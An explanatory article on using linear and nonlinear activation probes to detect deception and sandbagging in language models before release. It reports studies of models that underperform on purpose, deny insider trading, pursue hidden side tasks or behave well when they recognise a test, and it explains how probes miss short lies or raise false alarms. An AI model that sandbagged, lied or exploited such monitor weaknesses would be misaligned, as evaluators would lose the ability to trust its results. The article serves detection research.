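# Linear probes for deception and sandbagging as checks before an AI model is released

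## What is a probe check, and why run one before release?

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to score one property, such as whether the model is lying. Researchers have proposed running such probes before a developer releases a new model, alongside the usual capability tests. They hope the probes will detect lies and deliberate underperformance that are not evident from the model's text.

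Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 multiple-choice questions about work with dangerous pathogens, each with four options. The model gets 58 right, or 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It may know too little to help anyone build a weapon, or it may know the answers and be choosing wrong ones on purpose. The evaluator has to determine which, because a model that hides its knowledge in a test may still share it with a user.

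Researchers have built models that sandbag. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained two at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Both do badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language, so an evaluator who tested only in English would conclude that they were weak at maths. A model trained on purpose to have a known flaw is usually called a model organism. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify the underperforming ones. Methods that used only the models' text failed, because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model too well.

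### Why answers and reasoning may not be enough

More testing may help less than one would expect, because test questions tend to be recognisable as tests. A model that recognises them can behave well for as long as the test lasts, and further questions of the same sort then measure the same performance again. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Cooney and colleagues count it among the obstacles to any firm claim about what a model believes. Asking the model outright does not avoid the problem, since its reply is also output. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued early on, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that a model can answer a question about its own beliefs without consulting its internal state, because it only has to produce a reply that fits its training.

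Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought. If that text contains a plan to get the question wrong, the evaluator doesn't need a probe. But the text can leave out what drives the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, recommends reading these texts but concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious about the future, and its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls this view of a model's reasoning fragile. Probes instead use the numbers a model computes internally as it produces the text.

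### What a probe computes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levinstein and Herrmann's example phrase, "Mike Trout plays for the", has five tokens. The model assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector from that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vectors at all these stages are the model's activations. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined OPT-6.7b, a small Facebook model with 32 layers. Each layer has 4,096 numbers per token, so a single token produces about 131,000 numbers. Within a sentence, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence, because each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. Many early probes therefore took the last token's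 activations as input.

A linear probe usually takes the activations of one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_da_d + b$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_d$ are the activations, $w_1$ to $w_d$ are the weights, and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, the sum measures how far the activation vector lies along one direction in $d$-dimensional space. A property can be read with a weighted sum if some choice of weights gives higher scores to cases with the property than to cases without it, including cases not used to set the weights.

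A simple way to find the weights is to collect activations from deceptive text and from honest text, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method on true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. Logistic regression, which is more common, adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Neither method changes the language model itself.

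The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a large neural network applied to the activations might work out the answer itself, whereas a linear probe can do little more than find what is already there in an accessible form. Even so, a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts well by reversing his uncle's advice, and his predictions depend entirely on that advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions.

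### Lies, errors and role-play

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. This is broader than everyday usage, which normally also requires an intent to deceive. Strategic deception means misleading someone to reach a goal, and it does not always involve a lie. For example, a model asked whether it deleted a backup might reply that a nightly job manages the backups, which could be true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are not false. In such cases, a probe that detects only falsehood measures the wrong property.

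Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. Choosing a wrong option on purpose in the pathogen test more or less fits the definition of a lie. Writing deliberately clumsy code is also sandbagging, but it isn't a lie because the code asserts nothing.

Ordinary error differs from deception. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) separates truthfulness, the match between a model's statements and the facts, from honesty, the match between its statements and its beliefs. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore be honest and wrong. Hallucination, the confident production of false detail, usually counts as error, though some cases are hard to classify. Azaria and Mitchell report that an early version of GPT-4 completed the words "Pluto is the smallest" with a claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second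 largest. They attribute this to the model writing one token at a time, which makes a true ending hard to find after "smallest". They also suggest that the model may register the sentence as false after producing it. If so, a probe for falsehood could fire on such an error even though the model was not being deceptive.

Role-play is harder to classify, because a model that writes a villain's lines or obeys an instruction to answer incorrectly produces false sentences that need not mislead anyone. Cooney and colleagues add that some role-play prompts may lead a model to adopt the false belief temporarily, in which case its statement is not a lie by their definition. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* describes a detector that seemed to respond whenever a model did anything other than retrieve facts, including when it produced fiction. Training can also make it unclear whether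 a false statement is a lie. A model trained to call the sky green might still represent the sky as blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned the response without holding any belief about the sky's color.

All of this depends on the word "belief", and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Researchers mostly use a working test. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, counts a model as having a belief if it answers a range of related questions consistently. This test is sensible for facts about cities, but less useful for a sandbagging model, because its consistent answers may be what is in doubt.

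### Three uses of a probe

During testing, a probe can score each answer to the 200 pathogen questions, and the evaluator can look more closely at the answers with high scores. Before release, the evaluator can combine many such scores to judge whether the model shows a pattern of lying or holding back that should change how much anyone trusts its test results. After release, the probe can run on live conversations and raise an alert when a score is high.

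A pre-release probe check uses the scores of individual answers to reach a judgement about the whole model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names auditing before deployment as one use for tools that make models honest or detect their lies. Cooney and colleagues also list auditing as a use, along with monitoring and investigating incidents.

A check before release has to turn flags on individual answers into a verdict on the whole model. If a probe wrongly flags one honest answer in a hundred, an honest model that gives 1,000 answers will get about ten flags. A handful of flags therefore proves nothing until the evaluator knows how many an honest model would get on the same questions. The evaluator could also miss a deceptive model, because one that lies about a single subject may look fine on average. A false alarm in live monitoring may take a reviewer only a few minutes to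 handle, while a wrong verdict before release could delay a launch or let a deceptive model out.

### How to measure a probe

A probe gives each answer a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. The table gives invented counts for a test with 200 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
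| Honest answers | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, here 150 of 200 (75%). The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags, here 10 of 1,000 (1%). Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, here the mean of 75% and 99%, which is 87%. It is useful because plain accuracy can be high even for a useless probe when most answers are honest. A probe that flagged nothing would be right about 1,000 of the 1,200 answers, an accuracy of 83%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

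Moving the threshold changes all three figures. Researchers often set it so that the probe flags only a chosen share of a set of honest responses, called the calibration data. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research study that much later work builds on, set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. A threshold set on ordinary chat may flag far more than 1% of the honest answers in a test about pathogens, or less, so the choice of calibration data matters.

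AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. The example has 200,000 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, and AUROC is the share that the probe ranks correctly. A probe that scores answers at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

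A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of falsification cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one deceptive and one innocent turn, but under a strict limit on false alarms, the threshold depends on the few innocent turns with the highest scores. It has to be above most of those scores, and most deceptive cases can then fall below it. Anyone who wants to use a probe on a real model should ask for the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate, and what data the false-positive rate comes from.

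### Where the method came from

Probing in general goes back at least to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. The search for truth inside language models took off with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, who wanted to recover what a model knows independently of what it writes. Their method uses no labels. For each yes-no question it takes both possible answers, records the activations for each, and looks for weights that assign them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. It minimises the average of

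$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning one half to everything. Across ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated output. A further test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the output accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model remained high, at 83.8%.

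In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on sentences labeled true or false. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not strictly a linear probe.

Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on sentences containing "not". The supervised probes had scored about 82% on scientific facts. On negated versions of such facts they scored 37% to 41%, worse than guessing, and extra training on other negated sentences raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The unlabelled method did no better than 57%, in most cases because the probes had learned to detect the negation. A more general objection is that researchers can only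 train on sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and among these, the true sentences are also the ones that are commonly believed and easy to verify online. The training data therefore doesn't determine which of these properties the probe learns to detect.

Marks and Tegmark answered part of this. They trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that features that merely accompany truth would cancel out. On the two larger models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. They also added the probe's direction to the model's activations mid-computation. In the best case on their 13-billion-parameter model, this shifted the true-or-false output for false statements 85% of the way to its usual value for true ones, which is evidence that the model uses the direction rather than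 merely containing it. They acknowledged that their simple statements could not separate truth from common belief. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness.

Marks and Tegmark's definition of truth also does not cover deception. To build a deception probe, a researcher needs examples of the same model being honest and dishonest, and Zou and colleagues found an easy way to get them. They ran the same text through a model under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and compared the activations token by token. They used the main direction in the differences as the probe's weights. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. They tested the probe on dialogues, including one in which the model, cast as a student with a D-, tells the teacher it got a B+. It is debatable whether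 the model is lying or playing a role there, as it is for many lies that a prompt brings about. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nonetheless used the contrasting instructions for one of their two training sets.

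## How is a deception probe built, and what did Apollo Research's probe catch?

Most work on deception probes builds on a method published in February 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained a linear probe on short factual statements and tried it on much longer scenarios in which a model hid insider trading or failed a safety test on purpose. Cooney and colleagues have since rebuilt the probe on 31 open models.

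### One statement, two instructions

The recipe uses contrasting instructions from Zou and colleagues and gives the model the same sentence after each. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the fact that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. In one run, the instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." In the other, "a deceptive person" replaces "an honest person". The researcher places the fact after the instruction, as though the model had written it, and records the activations at each of the fact's tokens. The training text is therefore off-policy, meaning that the model did not generate it.

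The researcher discards the activations at the last five tokens, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect whether the statement is true, as earlier probes did. For example, "The blue whale is the" can still end in "largest" or "smallest", so it is not yet true or false. With the ending removed, the two runs differ only in the instruction. In their rebuilt versions, Natarajan and colleagues drop five tokens and use all the earlier ones, while Cooney and colleagues drop five words and use only the last five tokens that remain.

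The training data therefore contains no finished lie. The probe learns to distinguish which of the two instructions preceded the text, and researchers hope the same difference appears when a model decides to deceive without being told to. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive. But the two instructions differ by essentially one word, and a model that has just read "deceptive" may represent the topic of deception without intending to deceive anyone. A probe trained on that representation would give high scores to any text about deception, even honest text.

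### From activations to a score

The researcher next picks a layer, usually by trying several. Natarajan and colleagues compared layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and chose layer 20. Cooney and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model, using a separate set of prompted lies.

Some of the numbers in an activation vector vary much more widely than others, so the recipe puts them all on one scale. If $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th activation at token $t$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the training data, the normalised value is

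$$z_{t,i} = \frac{a_{t,i} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The score of a token is the weighted sum from the previous section, applied to these normalised values:

$$s_t = w \cdot z_t + b$$

Here $w \cdot z_t$ is short for $w_1z_{t,1} + \dots + w_dz_{t,d}$. Logistic regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the following quantity as small as possible over $N$ training tokens, where $y_n$ is $+1$ for a token under the deceptive instruction and $-1$ for a token under the honest one:

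$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\left(1 + e^{-y_n s_n}\right) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks when deceptive tokens get positive scores and honest tokens get negative ones. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. A probe has thousands of weights but is trained on only a few hundred statements (about 200 in each of the fact sets that Natarajan and colleagues wrote themselves). Many choices of weights will separate so little data perfectly, often by relying on features peculiar to those sentences. Penalising large weights favours patterns that many activations share. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and Natarajan and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = 1$.

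At test time, the model writes a response of $T$ tokens, and the probe scores each of them. The score of the response is the mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and training gives the probe the weights $(2, -1)$ and the constant $-0.5$. The model writes a three-token response with normalised activations $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$.

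| Token | Activations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |

The mean is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If the threshold is 0.6, the probe flags the response.

The probe is still linear when its scores are averaged over tokens. Averaging the three activation vectors first gives $(0.67, 0.17)$, and scoring that average gives 0.67 again. Two responses with the same average activation therefore get the same score, however their activations vary from token to token.

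To set the threshold, the researcher runs the model on everyday requests from a public dataset called Alpaca, computes $S$ for each answer, and picks the value that only 1% of the answers exceed. This step needs no examples of deception, so an evaluator can do it for a new model without having seen that model lie.

Cooney and colleagues train a new probe for every model they test, even when two models differ only by some extra training. A developer using this method before a release would have to train a new probe for the release candidate, but could reuse the text of the training set.

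Natarajan and colleagues measured how much each of these choices matters by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the selection of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model Apollo used, the wording accounted for 71.0%. An evaluator who adopts the recipe should probably put most of the effort into the two instructions, since a different pair can produce a very different probe from the same facts.

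It is slightly surprising that the layer matters so little, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that a small change, such as using a different layer, could change recall a lot. Both can be true, because a new layer can leave the ranking of responses nearly intact and still move many deceptive responses to the other side of the threshold.

### The trial on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

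Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They compared probes trained on the paired instructions with probes trained on simple role-playing scenarios, in which the model pretends to be a character with an incentive to lie.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the insider-trading test, the most elaborate of the test settings. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or deny it. In the sandbagging setting, the model answers questions from safety tests under instructions to do badly. In the role-play setting, it speaks as a character who has something to gain from a lie.

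Evaluators can label answers in these settings from the transcript. The tip and the trade both appear in the conversation, so a denial contradicts something the model has just read. Similarly, if a model has been told to fail, it is reasonable to suspect that a wrong answer is deliberate. Having this record makes the labels more reliable than guesses about what the model knew, but it also makes the test easier than the real task, in which the evaluator has no record of what the model is hiding. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the study on the organisation's website, acknowledges this and calls for trials in settings where the transcript does not reveal the deception.

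The probe trained on paired instructions separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the setting. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. However, Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in how the released code sets the threshold, and they put the detection rate for role-play at 73.2% instead of 96%.

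The AUROC and the detection rate come from different comparisons. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates deceptive from honest responses to the same kind of scene, such as denying insider trading and admitting it. The detection rate is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of responses in everyday chat, where nobody has a motive to lie. A probe could therefore reach a high detection rate just by detecting that a conversation is about fraud.

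To produce these results, a probe trained only on fragments of encyclopaedic facts had to generalise to a trading bot's messages to its manager. The study attracted attention because the two settings are so different. If each kind of lie left a completely different trace in the activations, a probe trained this way would have failed.

### Comparison with a judge that reads the text

For comparison, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge from the transcripts whether Llama had responded deceptively. The best probes did about as well as this judge. Apollo Research adds that the team had spent more time improving the probes than the judge, so the probes may have had an advantage.

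The model that read only the text did as well as the probe, but these tests could hardly have shown otherwise because the transcripts contained the evidence, such as the tip, the trade and the denial. The result shows that the probe can recover from activations what a reader could have worked out from the text. It doesn't show how well the probe would detect deception that the text conceals, which is what probes might add. The two methods may also make different mistakes despite their equal scores. If they miss different lies, an evaluator gains by using both.

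### Errors and the role-play objection

Apollo Research lists several kinds of failure. In one, the probe gave high scores to honest confessions, so it could flag a model for admitting that it had deceived someone earlier. An evaluator would want the opposite, since admitting deception is the behaviour to encourage.

In another failure, the individual token scores looked sensible, but their mean put the response on the wrong side of the threshold. In the toy example, adding three bland tokens with activations $(0.25, 0)$, which each score 0, lowers the response's mean score from 0.67 to 0.33. The first token's score is unchanged, but the response now passes. A model that tells one short lie in a long, truthful report could pass in the same way, without trying to evade the probe.

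Other errors had no obvious explanation. The team could not say why the probe gave a high score to at least one plainly honest response.

The false alarms on confessions are consistent with the probe partly detecting deception as a subject. Apollo Research also reports that the probe fired far less on ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception, and suggests that it may partly be detecting "deception-related" text. This can't fully explain the results, because the probe also ranked deceptive responses above honest ones within the same settings, where the subject is the same. But it is one reason why a threshold set on chat may flag too many honest answers in a test about fraud or weapons.

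Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Chughtai, who also co-authored the Apollo study, object to the test settings. The insider-trading prompt gives the model an elaborate persona named Alpha, so the model may only be playing a dishonest trader for a user who knows that the scene is fiction. The objection is stronger for the role-play and sandbagging settings. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether probes trained or tested on such cases would detect real strategic deception without examples of it, and that the existing examples may not qualify.

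Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were cautious too. They called probes promising for future monitoring but judged current performance "insufficient as a robust defence" against deception.

The researchers also tried other ways to build the probe. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios separated honest from deceptive responses well, but it did not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. It would therefore be nearly useless with a threshold set on chat, because a threshold high enough to avoid flagging chat answers would also miss many of the lies. A probe that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, did somewhat worse everywhere. A third version copied a method that Anthropic had used on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they meet a trigger. This method,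 which fits the probe to a single descriptive question with no scene around it, worked poorly. The most successful alternative was to ask the model about its answer.

### Asking a question afterwards

A follow-up probe reads the model's activations after the response has ended. In Apollo's version, the researcher adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the reply "No" to the conversation, and the probe reads the activations there. According to Apollo Research, this probe was nearly perfect at telling deceptive responses from ordinary chat.

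The idea is attractive for three reasons. The activations at the reply can reflect everything before it, so the probe doesn't have to average over a long response in which the lie takes up only a few words. The follow-up probe also reads the same word, "No", in every conversation, whereas an ordinary probe has to compare tokens about different subjects, such as share prices and cooking. Finally, if the model lied earlier, its "No" is also a lie, in answer to a direct question.

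Cooney and colleagues developed this into the Did-You-Lie probe. They instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and ask it which country a famous city is in. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Then they ask the model whether it lied and train the probe on the activations at its yes-or-no reply. They discard conversations in which an honest model falsely confesses. Without the lies that end in a denial, the probe could learn to tell "yes" from "no" instead of detecting lies.

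The extra question brought no overall gain on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy across the 31 models was 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.84 for the rebuilt Apollo probe. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the median to 0.79. The Did-You-Lie probe had a clearer advantage on models trained to deceive.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, add a refinement. They write the reply themselves and do so twice, once as a denial and once as an admission, and subtract one score from the other. For a linear probe, with $h$ for the activations at the reply, the difference is

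$$(w \cdot h_{\text{deny}} + b) - (w \cdot h_{\text{admit}} + b) = w \cdot (h_{\text{deny}} - h_{\text{admit}})$$

Taking the difference between the two scores removes the constant $b$ and anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. This should help with conversations that are merely about deception, because both versions have the same subject. If the probe really detects statements that the model believes to be false, the difference should also have opposite signs for lies and honest answers, because the denial is false after a lie and the admission is false after an honest answer.

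The follow-up question has to suit the behaviour being monitored. Hollinsworth and colleagues used follow-up probes to monitor AI agents, some of which were told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. The choice among three questions changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion parameters or more. In one set of long tasks, however, the general questions produced false positives, and the team had to ask specifically about actions towards a hidden side task. Someone evaluating a model before its release may not know what to ask about.

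A follow-up probe is still linear if its final step is a weighted sum, because the follow-up question changes only where the activations are read. The subtraction also keeps it linear. However, Cooney and colleagues searched over both linear methods and a small two-layer network, so some of the probes behind their medians may not be linear.

### Reading several layers

A single layer may not contain all the useful information. Even after a long search over training data, layers and settings, Cooney and colleagues found no single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, a strong open model, with a balanced accuracy above 0.91. They suggest that using more of the activations might do better.

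The simplest way is to train a separate linear probe on each of several layers and average the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this with six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Each probe reads one token near the end of the conversation. A logistic function then turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector takes the mean:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_\ell}}$$

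They leave out any layer whose probe has barely learned anything, which they define as a training loss of 0.6 or more. A probe that always gave both answers a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. All six layers passed in all of their final detectors, and the highest loss was 0.51.

Averaging the six probes mainly makes the detector more stable. It avoids relying on a single layer, and the other layers can offset one that behaves oddly on a new kind of text. Each probe is linear, but their average is not quite linear, because the logistic function flattens extreme scores before they are averaged. Averaging the raw scores $s_\ell$ instead would make the detector a single linear probe on the concatenated activations of all six layers. The difference is small, and one can still inspect the weights layer by layer.

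A detector is no longer linear if a small network replaces the weighted sum. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors of this kind, which pass each layer's activations through 256 intermediate units that output zero unless their input is positive. Such a network can respond to combinations of features. For example, it could give a high score only when exactly one of two features is present, which no weighted sum can do.

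### Reading many tokens and layers together

The averaging failure in Apollo's trial suggests a different improvement, which is to let the detector decide which tokens count. An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t s_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot z_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot z_u}}$$

The vector $q$ is learned in training, and tokens whose activations resemble it get more weight. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one, and if they are all equal, the detector is equivalent to the Apollo probe. In the toy response with three bland tokens added, suppose the detector puts a weight of 0.5 on the first token and 0.1 on each of the other five. The score is then 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is now above the threshold of 0.6. Each token's score is still a weighted sum, but the detector as a whole isn't linear because the weights $\alpha_t$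 depend on the activations.

The axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model it examines. It reads six of the model's layers at every token of the last user message and the model's reply. Each of the probe's four blocks combines information first across tokens, with each token drawing only on those before it, and then across layers. The probe computes its score from the final token.

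A second design from the same study, the covariance probe, which the team adapted from the company Goodfire, uses no attention. It joins the six layers at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers, $g_t$. It then computes the mean of these vectors over the tokens, as the Apollo probe in effect does, and also their covariance:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(g_t - \bar{g})(g_t - \bar{g})^\top$$

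The covariance shows which of the 64 numbers rise and fall together from token to token. Take two responses of two tokens each, one with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the other with $(0.5, 0.5)$ twice. Their averages are identical, so the toy linear probe gives both a score of 0. The covariance probe can tell them apart because one number falls as the other rises in the first response, while neither changes in the second. This probe ignores token order, and it isn't linear because it multiplies activations together.

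The detectors differ enormously in size. The numbers below are for a model with 4,096 activations per token at each layer, such as Qwen3.5-397B.

| Detector | What it reads | Values set in training | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's design | One layer, mean over the response | 4,097 | Yes |
| Average of linear probes | Six layers, one token | 24,582 | Each part, but not quite the whole |
| Average of small networks | Six layers, one token | 6,294,534 | No |
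| Covariance probe | Six layers, many tokens | 3,178,881 | No |
| Axial probe | Six layers, many tokens | 7,347,969 | No |

Larger detectors often perform little better than linear probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their four designs on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks. On most of the larger models, the designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on which the axial and covariance probes reached 0.98, the small networks 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. The two designs that read many tokens also did consistently better in a test where a hint led models to abandon an answer they believed.

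More training data also helped. The study's training set has 163,016 conversations, compared with a few hundred statements in the Apollo recipe, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the team had used all its training data. Even the average of linear probes therefore differs from Apollo's probe in its training data as well as its use of six layers, so its results can't be credited to the layers alone.

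Nonlinear probes are harder to interpret than linear ones. A transformer probe with seven million trained parameters might detect, from activations that encode the conversation, that the reply contradicts an earlier message. Its score could then be right even if the language model had not represented the contradiction itself. This hardly matters for live monitoring of agents, where the aim is to catch bad actions. It matters more when an evaluator uses a probe to claim that a model about to be released knows an answer and is hiding it.

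## How many false alarms does a probe raise?

The best-known false-positive rate for a deception probe is the 1% in Apollo's trial on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cooney and colleagues measured a detection rate for role-play of 73.2%, down from the published 96%, and could match the published figure only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's released code. Even if the 1% false-positive rate is accurate, it can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because honest answers may vastly outnumber lies and a long task gives the probe many chances to err.

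### The error in Apollo's threshold

The published method sets the threshold using the average score of each chat answer. The released code instead pools the individual token scores from all the chat answers and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of those scores exceed.

The two procedures can disagree in either direction. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so if all the chat answers had about the same mean, the top 1% of tokens would score well above any of those means, and the code's threshold would be too strict. But pooling also gives long answers more weight because they contain more tokens, which can make the threshold too lenient. For example, a dataset might contain 97 long answers of 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and three short answers of 10 tokens each, all scoring 2. The short answers supply only 30 of the 19,430 tokens, about 0.15%, so the code's threshold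 is below 1. All three short answers exceed it, and the false-positive rate is 3%. To flag no more than 1% of the answers, the threshold would have to be 2.

In Apollo's case, the code's threshold must have been too low. The new threshold caught fewer responses with the same probe and the same set of responses, so it must be higher than the old one. The old threshold therefore flagged more than 1% of ordinary chat answers. Cooney and colleagues report neither threshold and don't explain the gap. A few short, high-scoring answers would explain it, but that is a guess.

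The corrected figure covers only the role-play test. The appendix that describes the error gives no new detection rates for insider trading or sandbagging, so it doesn't show how far those would fall. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the Apollo study, for discussion and feedback, but don't report whether he accepts the correction.

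### When lies are rare

Suppose a developer runs a probe over 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are deceptive. A probe that catches 73.2% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones raises about 73 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7% of the transcripts it flags are deceptive. This estimate assumes that both rates, which come from role-play and everyday chat, also hold for the developer's transcripts.

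In general, if a share $\pi$ of the transcripts is deceptive, the true-positive rate is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The next table keeps the probe the same and changes only the number of deceptive transcripts.

| Deceptive transcripts in 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
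| 10,000 | 7,320 | 900 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 732 | 990 | 43% |
| 100 | 73 | 999 | 7% |
| 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate dropped to about 0.07% and the probe still caught the same share of deceptive transcripts.

Nobody knows which row applies to a new model, but deception rates in *AgentDecept* varied widely between models. The benchmark puts agents under pressure while they do everyday tasks in simulated apps, for example with an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. An AI judge then compares each agent's report with the record of what it did. Among runs with a clear judgment, the judge found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. If the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive runs and flagged 1% of honest ones for all three models, about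 96% of its flags on Gemini would be correct, and about 56% of those on Astra. On Claude it would raise about five flags, all of them false. The tasks are built to tempt the agent, so deception is presumably rarer in ordinary use and the share of correct flags lower.

An evaluator can't tell from a probe's error rates alone how likely a flag is to be correct. That also depends on how often the model lies. A flag is more likely to be a false alarm if the model hardly ever lies than if it lies often, and before a release the evaluator doesn't know how often the new model lies.

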